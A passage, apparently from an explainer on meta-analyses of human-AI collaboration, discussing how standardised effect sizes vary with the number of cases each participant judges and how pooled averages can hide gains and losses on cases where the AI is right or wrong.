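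Standardising the results creates another difficulty, because the standardised difference depends on how many cases each participant judges. Suppose a chart raises accuracy from 80% to 82%, and officers' true abilities vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. If each officer judges 20 applications, luck adds a lot of noise to the scores and the standardised difference is about 0.20. If each judges 200, there is less noise and the same 2 points become 0.35. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some experiments in their data measured accuracy on 500 images and others on as few as 15. Two standardised effects of the same size may therefore represent quite different changes in accuracy.

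Finally, all these analyses pool overall performance, so their averages can hide gains on cases the AI gets right and losses on cases it gets wrong. Meta-analysts would have to pool the two sets of cases separately to detect these effects, which they can do only if the original studies report results for each set.
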